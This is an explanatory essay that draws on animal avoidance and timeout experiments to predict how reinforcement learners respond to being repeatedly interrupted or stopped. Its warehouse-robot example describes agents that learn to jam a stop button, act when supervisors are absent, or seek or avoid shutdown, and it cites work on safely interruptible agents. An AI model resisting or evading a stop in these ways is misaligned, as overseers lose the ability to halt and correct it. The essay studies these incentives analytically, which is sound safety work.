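# What animal avoidance learning predicts about agents that are repeatedly interrupted

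## What an interruption can teach a learner

Animals and artificial agents both change their behavior in response to its consequences. When people repeatedly stop a machine in the middle of its work, the stops are consequences too, and the machine may learn something from them that nobody intended. Experimental psychologists have studied comparable situations since the early decades of the twentieth century, in rats, pigeons, dogs and people who could prevent, escape or merely expect something unpleasant. Computer scientists began studying the problem in machines later, mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial, error and numerical reward. In both fields, an interruption is an outside event that stops an agent or replaces its action while it is pursuing a task.

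Take a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse. The short way to the shelves runs through a corridor that staff also use, and a longer way runs around it. When people are in the corridor, an amber lamp lights up over the entrance. Each time the robot drives in under the lit lamp, a supervisor presses a button, and the robot halts and rolls back to the loading bay to start the trip again. After some weeks of this, the robot might have learned any of five things:

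1. To stop the dangerous act: it no longer drives into the corridor while people are there.
2. To avoid or respond to the lamp: it keeps clear of amber lamps, including one that hangs over an empty aisle.
3. To disable the stop: it blocks the button's radio signal, or picks moments when the supervisor is away.
4. To abandon the task: it stays in the loading bay and carries nothing.
5. Nothing: it drives in under the lamp as before.

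Several of these lessons look the same to a supervisor watching a robot that sits still while the lamp is lit. The supervisor can tell them apart only when something in the scene changes, for instance when the lamp lights over an empty corridor or the button breaks. Which lesson is best also depends on what the button is for. A robot that learns nothing from the button has failed if the button is meant to teach, but is close to ideal if the button is only an emergency brake, since the robot has also learned no reason to resist.

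### Terms from psychology

Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, defined punishment as a procedure in which an aversive event depends on a response, whatever effect it has on that response. Some psychologists had tried to define punishment as something that hurts, as people do in everyday speech. Church quoted one such attempt, "a relatively sudden and painful increase of stimulation" after some act, and objected that neither physical nor subjective descriptions of the unpleasant event had led to precision. The definition left the effect open because experiments had found different effects. Some punished responses faded, some soon recovered, and a few grew stronger.

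Later usage defines punishment by its effect on behaviour. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) reserves the word for events that suppress the behaviour that causes them. A shock too weak to slow a rat's lever pressing is therefore not a punisher, even if the rat detects it. This definition does not imply feeling, so the word can apply to a warehouse robot without any claim about what, if anything, the robot experiences.

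The suppressing event may add something unpleasant or take away something good. For the robot, losing points at each stop would be punishment by addition, and losing the delivery would be punishment by removal of reward. But Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that a loss of reward is not always a punishment. If the shelves close for repairs and deliveries stop earning anything, the robot will use the corridor less, but it has not been punished for using the corridor, because the reward is missing whatever it does. Psychologists call this extinction, the fading of a learned response when the event it depended on no longer occurs.

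A drop in corridor trips can also come from two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian learning, the learner picks up that one event predicts another regardless of what it does, for example that a stop follows the amber lamp. In instrumental learning, it picks up that its own act has a consequence, for example that driving into the corridor brings a stop. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues warn that punishment experiments nearly always contain both. A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever may quit because pressing brings the shock, or because the lever and the area around it have become frightening. They suggest adding a second lever that delivers food and never a shock. If the rat avoids only the first lever, it has learned about the act, but if it slows down on both, it is probably afraid of its surroundings. The warehouse equivalent would be a second job under the same lamp, such as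 reading shelf labels at the entrance, that never leads to a stop.

*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes active from passive avoidance. In active avoidance, the unpleasant event happens unless the learner makes a particular response. For example, a dog avoids a shock by jumping a barrier when a light comes on. In passive avoidance, the event happens only if the learner makes the response. A rat that has been shocked in the dark half of a box stays in the bright half, although rats prefer the dark.

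The robot that waits outside the corridor or goes around it shows passive avoidance, because any behavior except driving in avoids the interruption. A robot that sounds its horn until the staff step aside, then drives through uninterrupted, shows active avoidance, as does one that jams the button. Because the psychological definition covers both courtesy and sabotage, an engineer can learn only so much from the label alone.

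The amber lamp in this scene is a warning cue, a stimulus that regularly comes before the unpleasant event. A green lamp that came on after the last worker left would be a safety signal, because it would predict a period without stops.

Extinction also matters when the supervisor stops using the button. A robot that enters under the lit lamp and isn't stopped has reason to drop its caution, but one that always goes around never learns that the stops have ended, so its avoidance may continue for a long time. Such persistence is a difficulty for the two-factor theory, which holds that fear of the cue drives avoidance. Avoidance can also return after extinction. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* describes renewal, in which a response learned in one place and extinguished in another often reappears when the animal returns to the first. If robots resemble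 pigeons in this, caution learned in the main warehouse and lost in a test hall could reappear when the robot returns to the warehouse.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the robot in simpler terms. A state is a situation that the robot can distinguish from others, such as "at the corridor entrance, lamp lit". An action is something it can do in that state, such as enter, wait or go round. After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. In this example, delivering a box earns 10 points. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state or an action is the total future reward the robot expects from it, usually with later rewards counted for less. This discounting means that delay lowers the value of a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points count as 9 now if they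 are due one step later, and as 8.1 if they are due two steps later.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of action values, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, and correct one entry after every step. Q-learning does it like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, γ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best-looking action in the new state, whether or not the robot goes on to take it. Sarsa replaces that term with the value of a′, the action the robot actually takes next:

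Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning estimates how good an action would be if the robot always chose the best-looking action afterwards, while Sarsa estimates how good it is given how the robot actually behaves, including its slips. In a classic exercise, a simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses one point per step and a hundred for a fall, and it sometimes takes a random step. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the walker occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge because its estimates include the risk of a random step off the cliff.

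### Four ways an interruption enters learning

An interruption is like one of those random steps because the robot does something its policy did not choose. How the programmers record the event strongly affects what the robot learns from it. Suppose that at the entrance, with the lamp lit, the robot values entering at 9 and going round at 7. Once inside, it values driving on at 10. It assigns a value of 4 both to turning back towards the loading bay and to being back there. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Then the supervisor presses the button once.

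| How the interruption enters | What the record contains | New value of entering, Q-learning | New value of entering, Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit penalty | Reward of −5, after which the robot drives on | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Lost future reward | Reward of 0; the next state is the loading bay | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Forced action | Reward of 0; the next state is the corridor, the next action "turn back" | 9 | 6.3 |
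| Left out of the training data | Nothing | 9 | 9 |

Wherever the value of entering falls below 7, the robot will prefer the long way round on its next trip.

An explicit penalty is the closest equivalent to an electric shock. The designer deducts points whenever a supervisor steps in, and both algorithms respond because the deduction is part of the reward, r, which appears in both formulas. The penalty depends on the supervisor's intervention, not on the danger in the corridor, so the agent can avoid the five-point deduction either by staying out of the corridor or by jamming the button.

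An interruption can discourage a behavior without any explicit penalty if it makes the learner lose future reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to get outside, the robot now earns an average of 0.5 for the outdoor job, less than for sorting. The interruptions unintentionally discourage the more important job because the robot treats them as part of what happens outdoors.

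Orseau and Armstrong themselves propose treating the interruption as a forced action. While it lasts, the agent follows an "interruption policy" imposed from outside, and the record shows the imposed actions as if the agent had chosen them. In the table, Q-learning's estimate then stays at 9, because Q-learning uses the best-looking action in the corridor, which is still driving on. Sarsa's estimate drops, because Sarsa uses the action that took place, which was the forced retreat. Orseau and Armstrong prove a general version of this contrast. The physical event is the same in the second and third rows of the table, where the button is pressed and the robot halts and goes back to the bay. Whether a Q-learning robot learns to avoid the corridor depends on whether its programmers record the trip back as an event in the environment or as the robot's own action.

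Engineers also use forced actions to model a pilot taking the controls. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulate a drone whose steering commands a supervisor can replace for a limited time. The drone's policy keeps a running memory of its observations, which continues to update while the supervisor steers. After control returns to the policy, the risk of collision is higher. They tested three memory designs that account for the interruption, and the best reduced collisions after an override by 74 per cent. An agent's behaviour can therefore change after an interruption because its short-term memory was disturbed, even if it learned nothing about supervisors or stops.

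The remaining way is to delete the interrupted trips before training. This is the cleanest method for a single stop, as the last row of the table shows, but it is less reliable over many trips. Orseau and Armstrong note in passing that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose the warehouse supervisor presses the button only when somebody is standing in the robot's way. With those trips deleted, every corridor trip left in the data is quick and clear, so the corridor looks better than it is.

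### Three questions for every case

An interruption can be called aversive only if the behaviour it followed becomes rarer, and rarer than in a comparable learner that meets the same events at times unrelated to what it does. Someone's intention to make the interruption aversive is not evidence that it was. Church reviewed experiments built on this comparison and concluded that aversive events suppress a response more when they depend on it. The same review found that an aversive event can by itself make a response more frequent under some conditions and less frequent under others, so this kind of control group is necessary.

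A count of stops is not enough to tell which of the five lessons a learner has learned. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) studies robots that learn manipulation tasks in the real world. On five tasks, the share of steps in which an operator intervened fell to near zero. This meant less work for the operator, but the decline alone could fit a robot that had mastered the task, one that had learned to do very little, or one that had found a way to prevent the operator from intervening. Telling these apart requires measuring task success as well, and varying the cue, the act and the means of stopping separately.

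To find out whether the lesson lasts after the interruptions stop, researchers have to remove the supervisor and watch what the learner does, as psychologists do when they switch off the shock. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies a version of this test to artificial agents. It records how often an expert steps in and also evaluates the trained policy with the expert's interventions removed. A short test can still mislead in either direction. A robot that keeps avoiding the corridor may never have found out that the stops are over, and one that has returned to its old route may become cautious again in another building.

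## Do animals avoid a pause in reward? Timeout experiments with pigeons and rats

Most avoidance experiments use electric shock, which makes them an awkward guide to machines that people stop. When someone presses the button in the warehouse, the robot isn't hurt but stops earning reward for a while. The closest equivalent in the animal laboratory is the timeout, a signalled period in which an animal cannot earn reward. For example, a hungry pigeon pecks a lit disc, called a key, and occasionally gets grain. Then the key changes colour or the lights go out, and pecking brings nothing for the next half minute or five minutes.

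A timeout takes away future reward without adding an explicit penalty. It is often milder than a real interruption, because many timeout experiments freeze the food schedule and restart it where it left off, whereas a robot that has to go back to the loading bay loses its progress.

In *Timeout from Reinforcement* (2007), Hackenberg and Defulio trace the definition of the timeout to Ferster and Skinner, who described it in 1957 as a signalled period of extinction. They also report that the timeout became the most common behavioural technique among teachers, parents and clinicians, while laboratory research on why it works declined. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments with only a few animals each.

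### Is it the pause or the food?

Experimenters can test in two ways whether an animal dislikes a timeout. They can make a response trigger a timeout and see whether the animal responds less often, or make a response hold off a timeout and see whether the animal keeps responding. Both kinds of results had accumulated by the time Leitenberg reviewed the evidence in *Is time-out from positive reinforcement an aversive event?* (1965). According to Hackenberg and Defulio, Leitenberg concluded that timeouts can be aversive in at least some circumstances, although the evidence was sometimes conflicting and hard to interpret.

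The main difficulty was a confound, because an animal that avoids timeouts also gets more food. Suppose that grain arrives once a minute on average, except during timeouts, and that timeouts fill half of every hour unless the pigeon prevents them. A pigeon that does nothing gets 30 portions an hour, and one that prevents every timeout gets 60, so the second bird may be working for the extra grain. Punishment experiments have the same flaw, because a bird that makes the punished response less often has fewer timeouts and more time to eat.

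For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. A robot that blocks the stop signal because doing so leads to more deliveries is a problem whether or not it finds being stopped aversive. But the two explanations predict different behavior when resisting a stop earns nothing extra. A learner that resisted only to get more food should then give up resisting, while one for which the pause itself has become aversive should continue.

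Holtyn (2012), in *Avoidance of Timeout from Response-Independent Schedules of Food or Sucrose Water*, reviews several experiments that distinguished between the two explanations. In 1977 Branch, Nicholson and Dworkin compared timeouts that animals caused by responding with timeouts that came at the same times whatever the animals did. Responding fell by 35 to 50 per cent, but only when it caused the timeouts, so by this test the timeout was a punishment.

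Kaufman and Baron had already taken another approach in 1968, in which rats could put off the pause only by delaying their next milk. A rat's first two lever presses each brought milk. The third brought nothing, but the rat had to make it to restart the cycle. Normally the rats made most of their presses less than 4 seconds apart. Kaufman and Baron then made the third press start a timeout. With timeouts of 10 seconds, the three rats waited an average of 4, 8 and 8 seconds before the third press. With timeouts of two minutes, they waited 62, 26 and 29 seconds. Because waiting delayed their next milk, the rats could not have been doing it to get more food.

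Pietras and Hackenberg (2000) ran the corresponding avoidance test with pigeons. A peck at the start of each trial moved the timeout to the end of the trial without cancelling it, so the overall amounts of food and timeout stayed the same. The pigeons pecked anyway, and kept pecking even when each postponement lengthened the timeout and substantially reduced their food.

Hackenberg and Defulio concede that this does not quite settle whether the pigeons were avoiding the timeout itself, because a peck that moves the timeout to the end also brings the food closer. They doubt that any timeout experiment can separate the two explanations, since a timeout is aversive only compared with the period it interrupts. The same ambiguity applies to machines. A reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers 10 points now to 12 points three steps later, because discounting reduces the 12 points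 to 8.7. Such a learner would put off a pause even when this lowered its total reward, as the pigeons did, without any dislike of pauses as such.

Timeouts can clearly punish, but how much a given timeout will punish is much harder to predict, and longer timeouts do not reliably have stronger effects. Longer timeouts suppressed behaviour more in Kaufman and Baron's rats, but Holtyn also describes an experiment in which pigeons reduced a punished response about equally for timeouts of 5, 10 and 20 seconds. In another experiment, Nader and Morgan gave rhesus monkeys timeouts while they pressed a lever for cocaine. The monkeys took less cocaine in 65 per cent of 48 combinations of dose and timeout length, with no systematic difference between timeouts of 10 seconds and a minute.

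### Pigeons that put off a timeout

The most detailed study of timeout avoidance, *Discriminated Timeout Avoidance in Pigeons* (Defulio and Hackenberg, 2007), gave pigeons one key for earning food and another for postponing the timeout. Pecking the food key produced food at irregular intervals. In the first of two experiments, according to Holtyn, food came about every six minutes. A timeout was due after 15, 30 or 60 seconds, depending on the condition, and each peck on the postponement key restarted that countdown. The timeouts lasted between 15 seconds and ten minutes.

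The food key also worked as a clock, changing appearance twice during the countdown to mark the early, middle and late stages. These changes did not depend on the bird's pecks on the food key. A peck on the postponement key restarted the full countdown and brought back the early stimulus.

The pigeons learned to use both keys. They did most of their pecking for food during the early stage and most of their postponing during the middle and late stages. Postponing later takes fewer pecks, because a peck 29 seconds into a 30-second countdown gains the bird 29 seconds, while a peck after one second gains it only one. The birds also postponed more often when each peck gained them less time.

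Holtyn describes one bird with a 15-second countdown, where four perfectly spaced pecks a minute would have prevented every timeout. The bird averaged 4.4 pecks a minute when timeouts lasted 15 or 30 seconds, 5.2 when they lasted 75 seconds and 3.6 when they lasted 150. It pecked little more than it had to at the shorter durations and too seldom to prevent every timeout at the longest, although a bird that never postponed would have spent ten-elevenths of its time in timeout. Defulio and Hackenberg found no consistent effect of making timeouts longer relative to the countdown, except that some birds' postponing broke down when timeouts were ten times as long as the countdown.

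One reason for this insensitivity may be that successful avoiders seldom find out how long a timeout lasts. In 1965, Thomas had found a different pattern using a similar changing key. Pigeons pecked one key about 140 times for each portion of food, and a peck on the other key postponed the next timeout by a minute. They postponed 1.7 times a minute when timeouts lasted half a minute, 1.9 times when they lasted two minutes and 3.2 times when they lasted five. With fifteen-minute timeouts, the rate dropped to 0.9, too low to prevent every timeout. In both studies, postponing was most frequent in the last stage before the timeout.

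Defulio and Hackenberg concluded that the warning stimuli mainly marked the periods when a peck would do most good. Another possibility, in line with two-factor theory, is that the birds pecked to get rid of the late stimulus itself. In their second experiment, Defulio and Hackenberg tested the role of the stimuli more directly by making pecks less effective at postponing the timeout, or completely ineffective, while certain stimuli were on. The birds typically shifted their pecks to whichever stimuli made postponing more effective. When the researchers removed the stimuli altogether, postponing fell markedly, and it recovered when they brought the stimuli back.

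An engineer might add a warning lamp to give a robot time to stop safely, but if the robot can postpone the stop, the lamp also signals when to do so. The pigeons postponed timeouts much less without such a signal.

Defulio and Hackenberg saw close parallels with shock avoidance and took them as further evidence that timeouts are aversive. Rats that press a lever to postpone shocks also press less often when each press delays the shock longer, and in both cases warning stimuli mark when a response is most useful. These parallels are good evidence that the two kinds of avoidance follow similar timing rules, but weaker evidence about motive. Birds that postponed timeouts well also got more food, so Leitenberg's confound still applies.

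Shock and timeout also differ. Above a minimum strength of roughly one milliampere, stronger shocks do not make animals avoid them more. Holtyn's rats, however, avoided timeouts more as the food they stood to miss became more frequent. The two events can also provoke different behaviour. Pigeons readily peck at other pigeons, or at stuffed ones, when food stops coming, but *Avian Emotions* (Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta, 2019) reports that they do not seem to attack a stuffed pigeon when they receive shocks.

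### Animals that stop the work themselves

Animals can also work to get the same kind of pause. In 1961 Azrin rewarded pigeons with food for completing a fixed number of pecks and gave them a second key that switched this arrangement off for a while. The pigeons used the second key when the number of pecks required was high. They were turning off their only source of food in the box, which suggests that the work itself had become aversive.

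Hackenberg and Defulio describe a similar result from a clinic. In 1977 Solnick, Rincover and Peterson used timeouts to discourage tantrums in a child with a developmental disability, and the tantrums increased. The child was using the pauses for self-stimulation, a repetitive activity the child evidently found rewarding. The timeouts worked as punishment only when the experimenters physically prevented the self-stimulation. Timeouts also backfired at first with a second child, who spat and self-injured. The experimenters kept the timeouts the same but added new toys and much more company to the time between them, and the timeouts then reduced the behaviour.

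Rats will also work for breaks from an avoidance task. In a 1962 experiment by Verhave, presses on one lever postponed shocks, and a set number of presses on a second lever started a signalled period in which no shocks came and the rat did not have to press. Galuska and Perone (2007), in *Resistance to Change in Schedules of Avoidance and Timeout from Avoidance*, note that Verhave had trouble keeping the rats working for these breaks and considered them a weak reward. Later experiments found the breaks much more effective as a reward.

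In Galuska and Perone's first experiment, rats could press a lever to cancel shocks scheduled about once a minute. Six times in a session a flashing light came on, and while it flashed, ten presses earned a break of five or eight minutes. The three rats avoided at least 95 per cent of the scheduled shocks. When Galuska and Perone halved the rate of scheduled shocks, the rats pressed less to avoid them but kept pressing for breaks at nearly the same rate. One rat's avoidance presses fell from 18.7 to 12.2 a minute, while its presses for breaks fell only from 19.0 to 18.3.

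These rats hardly ever received a shock while working, so a break spared them very little pain. It did spare them the pressing, and perhaps also a setting they associated with shock. The experiment does not show which mattered more.

Rats can also keep taking breaks after the shocks have stopped. Galizio (1999) switched off all the shocks after at least 230 sessions with two levers. The rats stopped pressing the avoidance lever within 2 to 15 sessions but pressed the break lever for longer, one of them for more than 100 sessions. Galuska and Perone point out that this may have happened because Galizio's rats spent most of each session on a break and so had little opportunity to discover that the task had become safe. In their own second experiment, they reduced this problem by spacing out the opportunities for a break, but presses for breaks were still more persistent than avoidance.

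### When a pause is worth avoiding

The two sets of results are consistent if animals respond to the difference in value between carrying on and pausing. An animal has reason to avoid a pause when carrying on is worth more to it than pausing, and to seek one when carrying on is worth less. Hackenberg and Defulio say that, at minimum, the interrupted period must be more rewarding than the timeout for timeout to work as a punishment. Avoiding the pause also takes effort, so an animal may not avoid it if the difference is small.

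Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses half a point for each minute of driving, to account for energy and wear. A supervisor's stop takes ten minutes out of a fixed-length shift.

| Situation | Carrying on, points per minute | Pausing, points per minute | Effect of a ten-minute stop | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear route, a delivery every 5 minutes | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 | −15 | Avoid the stop |
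| Congested route, a delivery every 25 minutes | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 | +1 | Seek the stop |
| Clear route, but the robot stands on a charger worth 2 points a minute while stopped | 1.5 | 2 | +5 | Seek the stop |

In the first case, the robot gains by preventing the stop if doing so loses it fewer than 15 points. The congested route resembles the situation of Azrin's pigeons, and the charger resembles that of the child who enjoyed the timeouts. The stop button is the same in the first two rows, so a robot could learn to avoid being stopped one month and to get itself stopped the next because the traffic had changed. The same comparison applies to simple reinforcement learners with access to an off switch.

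The loss is smaller if the shift is extended to make up for the stop. A delivery that would have come in one minute comes in eleven, and a robot that discounts by one per cent a minute values it at 8.95 points, down from 9.9. A robot that did not discount would lose nothing. Rats in Holtyn's experiments were in a similar position. Each session lasted until the rat had spent 60 minutes outside timeout, and the food schedule paused during timeouts. The rats still avoided timeouts, even though this only brought the food sooner and did not add to it.

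Holtyn's 16 rats provide some of the best evidence for the rule. The rats didn't have to work for food, but a 30-second timeout began whenever 30 seconds passed without a lever press. Holtyn varied how often the food came, from twice a minute to once in eight minutes, and the rats generally pressed more when it came more often. In the first ten minutes of a session, one rat pressed about 59 times a minute when food came most often and about 5 times a minute when it came least often. Before the main experiment, Holtyn tried to train some of the rats with plain water, which they could drink freely in their home cages. They hadn't learned to avoid the timeouts after 35 sessions, but they did learn when Holtyn replaced the plain water with sugar water.

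In other experiments, however, animals avoided timeouts more when food was scarce. Thomas found this in pigeons in 1964 and 1965, and van Haaren and Anderson found it in most of their rats in 1998. The pigeons in the 1964 experiment also had to peck for their food, and when food became plentiful they stopped postponing timeouts altogether, probably because they were too busy pecking. Similarly, a robot that leaves its stop button alone while it is busy may still be motivated to avoid being stopped, and an engineer could miss this.

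That explanation does not cover the experiments in which food was free. Holtyn suspected that pigeons, which have only a few seconds to eat before the grain disappears, were watching the feeder when they could have been pecking the key. But adding a similar time limit for rats did not change the pattern. Holtyn then suggested that the order of the conditions was responsible, because the animals in the conflicting studies had gone through the scarce-food condition first and timeouts may become less effective with repetition. Of 15 rats that returned to the highest rate of food, 11 avoided timeouts less than they had at first. Holtyn proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and no study in Holtyn's review had tested it directly.

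Kaufman and Baron found that timeouts suppressed lever pressing less in hungrier rats, and studies of shock have found the same. Yet a hungrier rat should value its working time more and so do more to protect it. Presumably hunger made the pause worse but also raised the value of the food that the punished behaviour earned. The rule is therefore better at predicting whether an animal will avoid or seek a pause than how strongly it will do so.

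### Warnings of a pause and warnings of pain

Timeout and shock differ most clearly in how animals behave just before them. *Conditioned acceleration and conditioned suppression in pigeons* (Leitenberg, 1966) reports two experiments in which pigeons pecked for food that became available at irregular intervals and were given signals for different unpleasant events. The birds pecked more slowly during the signal for shock and faster during the signal for a timeout. In Leitenberg's terms, these effects are conditioned suppression and conditioned acceleration. Both appeared whether or not the event depended on the birds' responses. Signals for a loud noise or a loud tone did not change how fast the birds pecked.

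On this kind of schedule, a clock determines when the next food becomes available, so pecking faster brings little or no extra grain. That makes it less likely that the pigeons were stocking up before the pause. Frustration is another possible explanation. Papini and colleagues describe it as a temporary state that follows when an expected reward fails to appear, and more vigorous behaviour is one of its recognised effects. The signal may have caused some frustration before the pause began. Leitenberg's result is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

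Animals do not always respond faster before a timeout, either. Ferster reported in 1960 that a stimulus before a timeout suppressed responding when the schedule rewarded only slow, widely spaced responses. Defulio and Hackenberg's pigeons, which could postpone the timeout, pecked for food mostly early in the countdown and turned to the postponement key as the timeout approached. An animal's behavior during a warning seems to depend on how it earns its reward and whether it can do anything about the pause.

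These experiments predict that an agent warned of a coming stop will show a burst of activity more often than it will freeze. When the warehouse robot sees the amber lamp and cannot prevent the stop, it might speed up whatever it is already doing. A robot already driving into the corridor would drive in faster while people are inside. If the robot can delay the stop, it should keep working at first and delay the stop shortly before it is due. Slowing down would be more likely if the lamp had come to predict damage.

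A reinforcement learner could show the same haste without anything like frustration. Suppose the robot is three minutes from completing a delivery, or two if it hurries, and a ten-minute stop begins in two and a half minutes. If it hurries, the 10 points arrive after two minutes and are worth 9.8 now, at the same discount of one per cent a minute. At its normal pace, they arrive after 13 minutes and are worth 8.8. The robot therefore gains by hurrying as long as the penalty for doing so is less than about one point. A designer could remove this incentive by crediting the delivery as though the stop had not happened, and the robot should then no longer hurry. Leitenberg's pigeons sped up although they had little or nothing to gain from it, so the same remedy might not have worked on them.

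## Learning the warning cue without the punished act: rats, people and fenced cattle

Leitenberg's pigeons pecked more slowly during a signal for shock, whether or not their pecking caused the shock. So an animal that slows down at a warning may not have learned that its own behaviour brings on the unpleasant event. Similarly, a warehouse robot that halts whenever the amber lamp is lit may have learned only about the lamp. If so, it may drive into the corridor as usual when the lamp lights up late.

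### Shock for an act and shock after a cue

In punishment, the shock depends on what the animal does, whereas in conditioned suppression it follows a cue regardless of what the animal does. Estes suspected in the 1940s that the two work in much the same way. In an experiment that Church describes, Estes shocked rats about every 30 seconds, but never during a lever press or just after one. These rats pressed about as little as rats that were shocked for every press. Estes concluded that many effects of punishment come from general fear and have little to do with the particular act.

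Hunt and Brady found in 1955 that punishment and unavoidable shock affect behavior in similar but not identical ways. They trained rats to press a lever for food and then introduced a signal that lasted three minutes. Some rats received a shock for every press during the signal, while others received two shocks when it ended, whatever they had done. Both groups almost stopped pressing while the signal was on. But the punished rats kept starting to press and breaking off, while the rats that could not prevent the shocks crouched, froze and defecated. The rats that could not prevent the shocks also pressed less when the signal was off, and took much longer to recover once the shocks had stopped.

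Church concluded from this experiment and a similar one by Azrin with pigeons that shocks that depend on an act suppress that act more than shocks that don't, but suppress other behaviour less and lose their effect sooner. They may also work at lower strengths. Annau and Kamin found that a shock of 0.28 milliamperes was too weak for a cue paired with it to suppress rats' behaviour, but strong enough to work as a punishment.

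In *Punishment*, Solomon (1964) followed the psychologist Mowrer in applying two-factor theory to punishment. When a rat is shocked for pressing a lever, the sight and touch of the lever and the sensations of pressing it become frightening, just as a tone paired with shock would. The rat then learns to do something else, because that relieves the fear. On this account, a punished act produces its own warning cue, and Solomon expected findings about cues and avoidance to carry over to punishment. If the same fear underlies both, an animal that readily learns to fear a cue should also readily learn to stop a punished act.

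To find out how much the link between act and shock matters, researchers need to compare animals that get the same shocks at the same times. The obvious method is to pair animals and let one animal's presses shock both. Church pointed out that this can produce a difference even if the link is irrelevant, because some animals are more sensitive to shock than others. If the passive partner is more sensitive, it stops pressing first, and the controlling animal gives itself a few more shocks before it stops too. If the controlling animal is more sensitive, it soon stops, which ends the shocks for both, and its partner keeps pressing indefinitely. On average, the passive partners will therefore press more.

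Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, avoided this problem by comparing each mouse with itself. Eight mice had access to one lever for five minutes, and every eighth press brought a mild shock. They then had five minutes with another lever, while the equipment replayed the same shocks at the same times regardless of what the mice did. Pressing either lever earned food. The mice pressed less on the lever that caused the shocks, and the difference grew over three days. Their preference for the other lever did not fall, although just as many shocks had accompanied it. The experiment was small, but fear of the shocks or of the box cannot explain the result.

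### Rats that feared the cue and kept pressing

The mice's shocks followed their presses directly. In many real situations, an act brings on a warning first and the unpleasant event later, so the learner has to connect the act to the warning and the warning to the event. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, measured both kinds of learning. They trained 48 hungry rats to press two levers, each of which delivered a food pellet about every 30 seconds as long as the rat kept pressing it. For the next six days, presses on one lever also turned on a ten-second signal about once a minute, which ended with a shock to the feet. Presses on the other lever turned on a different signal on the same schedule, but without a shock. One signal was a tone and the other a flashing light.

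A rat that had learned to fear the dangerous signal would press less while it was on, and one that had learned which lever produced the signal would also press that lever less at other times. On average, the 48 rats did both, but individuals differed sharply. A clustering program sorted them into 15 rats that largely gave up the dangerous lever and 33 that did not. The 33 showed no less fear of the signal than the 15. Before the shocks began, the two groups had also pressed about as much for food, so there was no sign that the 33 wanted it more.

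The 33 rats pressed both levers somewhat less than before, instead of avoiding only the one that led to shock. Rats do the same when shocks arrive regardless of what they do. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues concluded that these rats behaved as though they were not causing the shocks. They had learned that the signal was dangerous, but not how they had brought it on. Across all the rats, fear of the signal and avoidance of the lever were largely unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one fear underlies both.

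Some of these rats may have known what the lever did but been unable to hold back. If so, they had trouble only with that lever, since they held back well enough during the signal. Weak shocks did not explain the failure. The experimenters raised the current for rats that did not slow down, so the 33 tended to end up with stronger shocks than the 15.

Dividing the rats into two groups is somewhat arbitrary, because three groups fitted the data about as well. The three-way division separated out four females that at first almost stopped pressing either lever. Within a few days they had gone back to the safe lever, and by the end they avoided the dangerous one more than any other group. These rats reacted indiscriminately before they learned which act to avoid. A robot that at first refuses to go anywhere near the corridor might likewise become more discerning with experience, provided it keeps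 trying other things.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues thought that so many rats had failed because presses so seldom led to shock. Arithmetic supports this. A timer made a signal available about once a minute, and the next press on the dangerous lever triggered the signal. Leaving aside the signal's length, a rat that pressed 20 times a minute would trigger one about every 63 seconds, and a rat that pressed twice a minute would trigger one about every 90 seconds. A rat that cut its pressing by nine-tenths would therefore still receive about 70 per cent as many shocks. The mice in the 2026 experiment received a shock for every eighth press, so pressing half as often halved their shocks. The rats had to stop almost completely before they could notice much difference, while the mice could notice one just by slowing down.

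Avoiding the dangerous lever also meant losing up to half of the food, because each lever had its own food timer. This could make even a rat that knew which lever was dangerous reluctant to stop pressing it, but it would not explain why the 33 rats also pressed the safe lever less.

### The same division in people

Rats cannot report what they believe about a lever, so Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, turned the experiment into a computer game for people, who can. In the game, 135 psychology students "traded" with two planets by clicking on them, and each click had a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 points. After six minutes, each click on one of the planets also had a 20 per cent chance of attracting a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points six seconds after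 it appeared. Clicks on the other planet attracted a different, harmless ship just as often. About half the times a ship appeared, players could spend 50 points on a shield that blocked any attack.

After nine minutes with the pirates, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet, and the other 92 still clicked on both planets about equally. The 92 disliked the attacks just as much and blamed the correct ship for them, but they were much less sure which planet brought that ship.

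The players' beliefs were consistent even when they were wrong. For example, someone who thinks that a planet attracts the pirate ship on 30 per cent of clicks, and that this ship attacks 90 per cent of the time, should expect an attack after 27 per cent of clicks. In both groups, the players' direct estimates of how often clicks led to attacks were close to what they would get by multiplying the other two estimates. The 92 evidently reasoned from what they believed about the ships, but had the wrong information about the planets.

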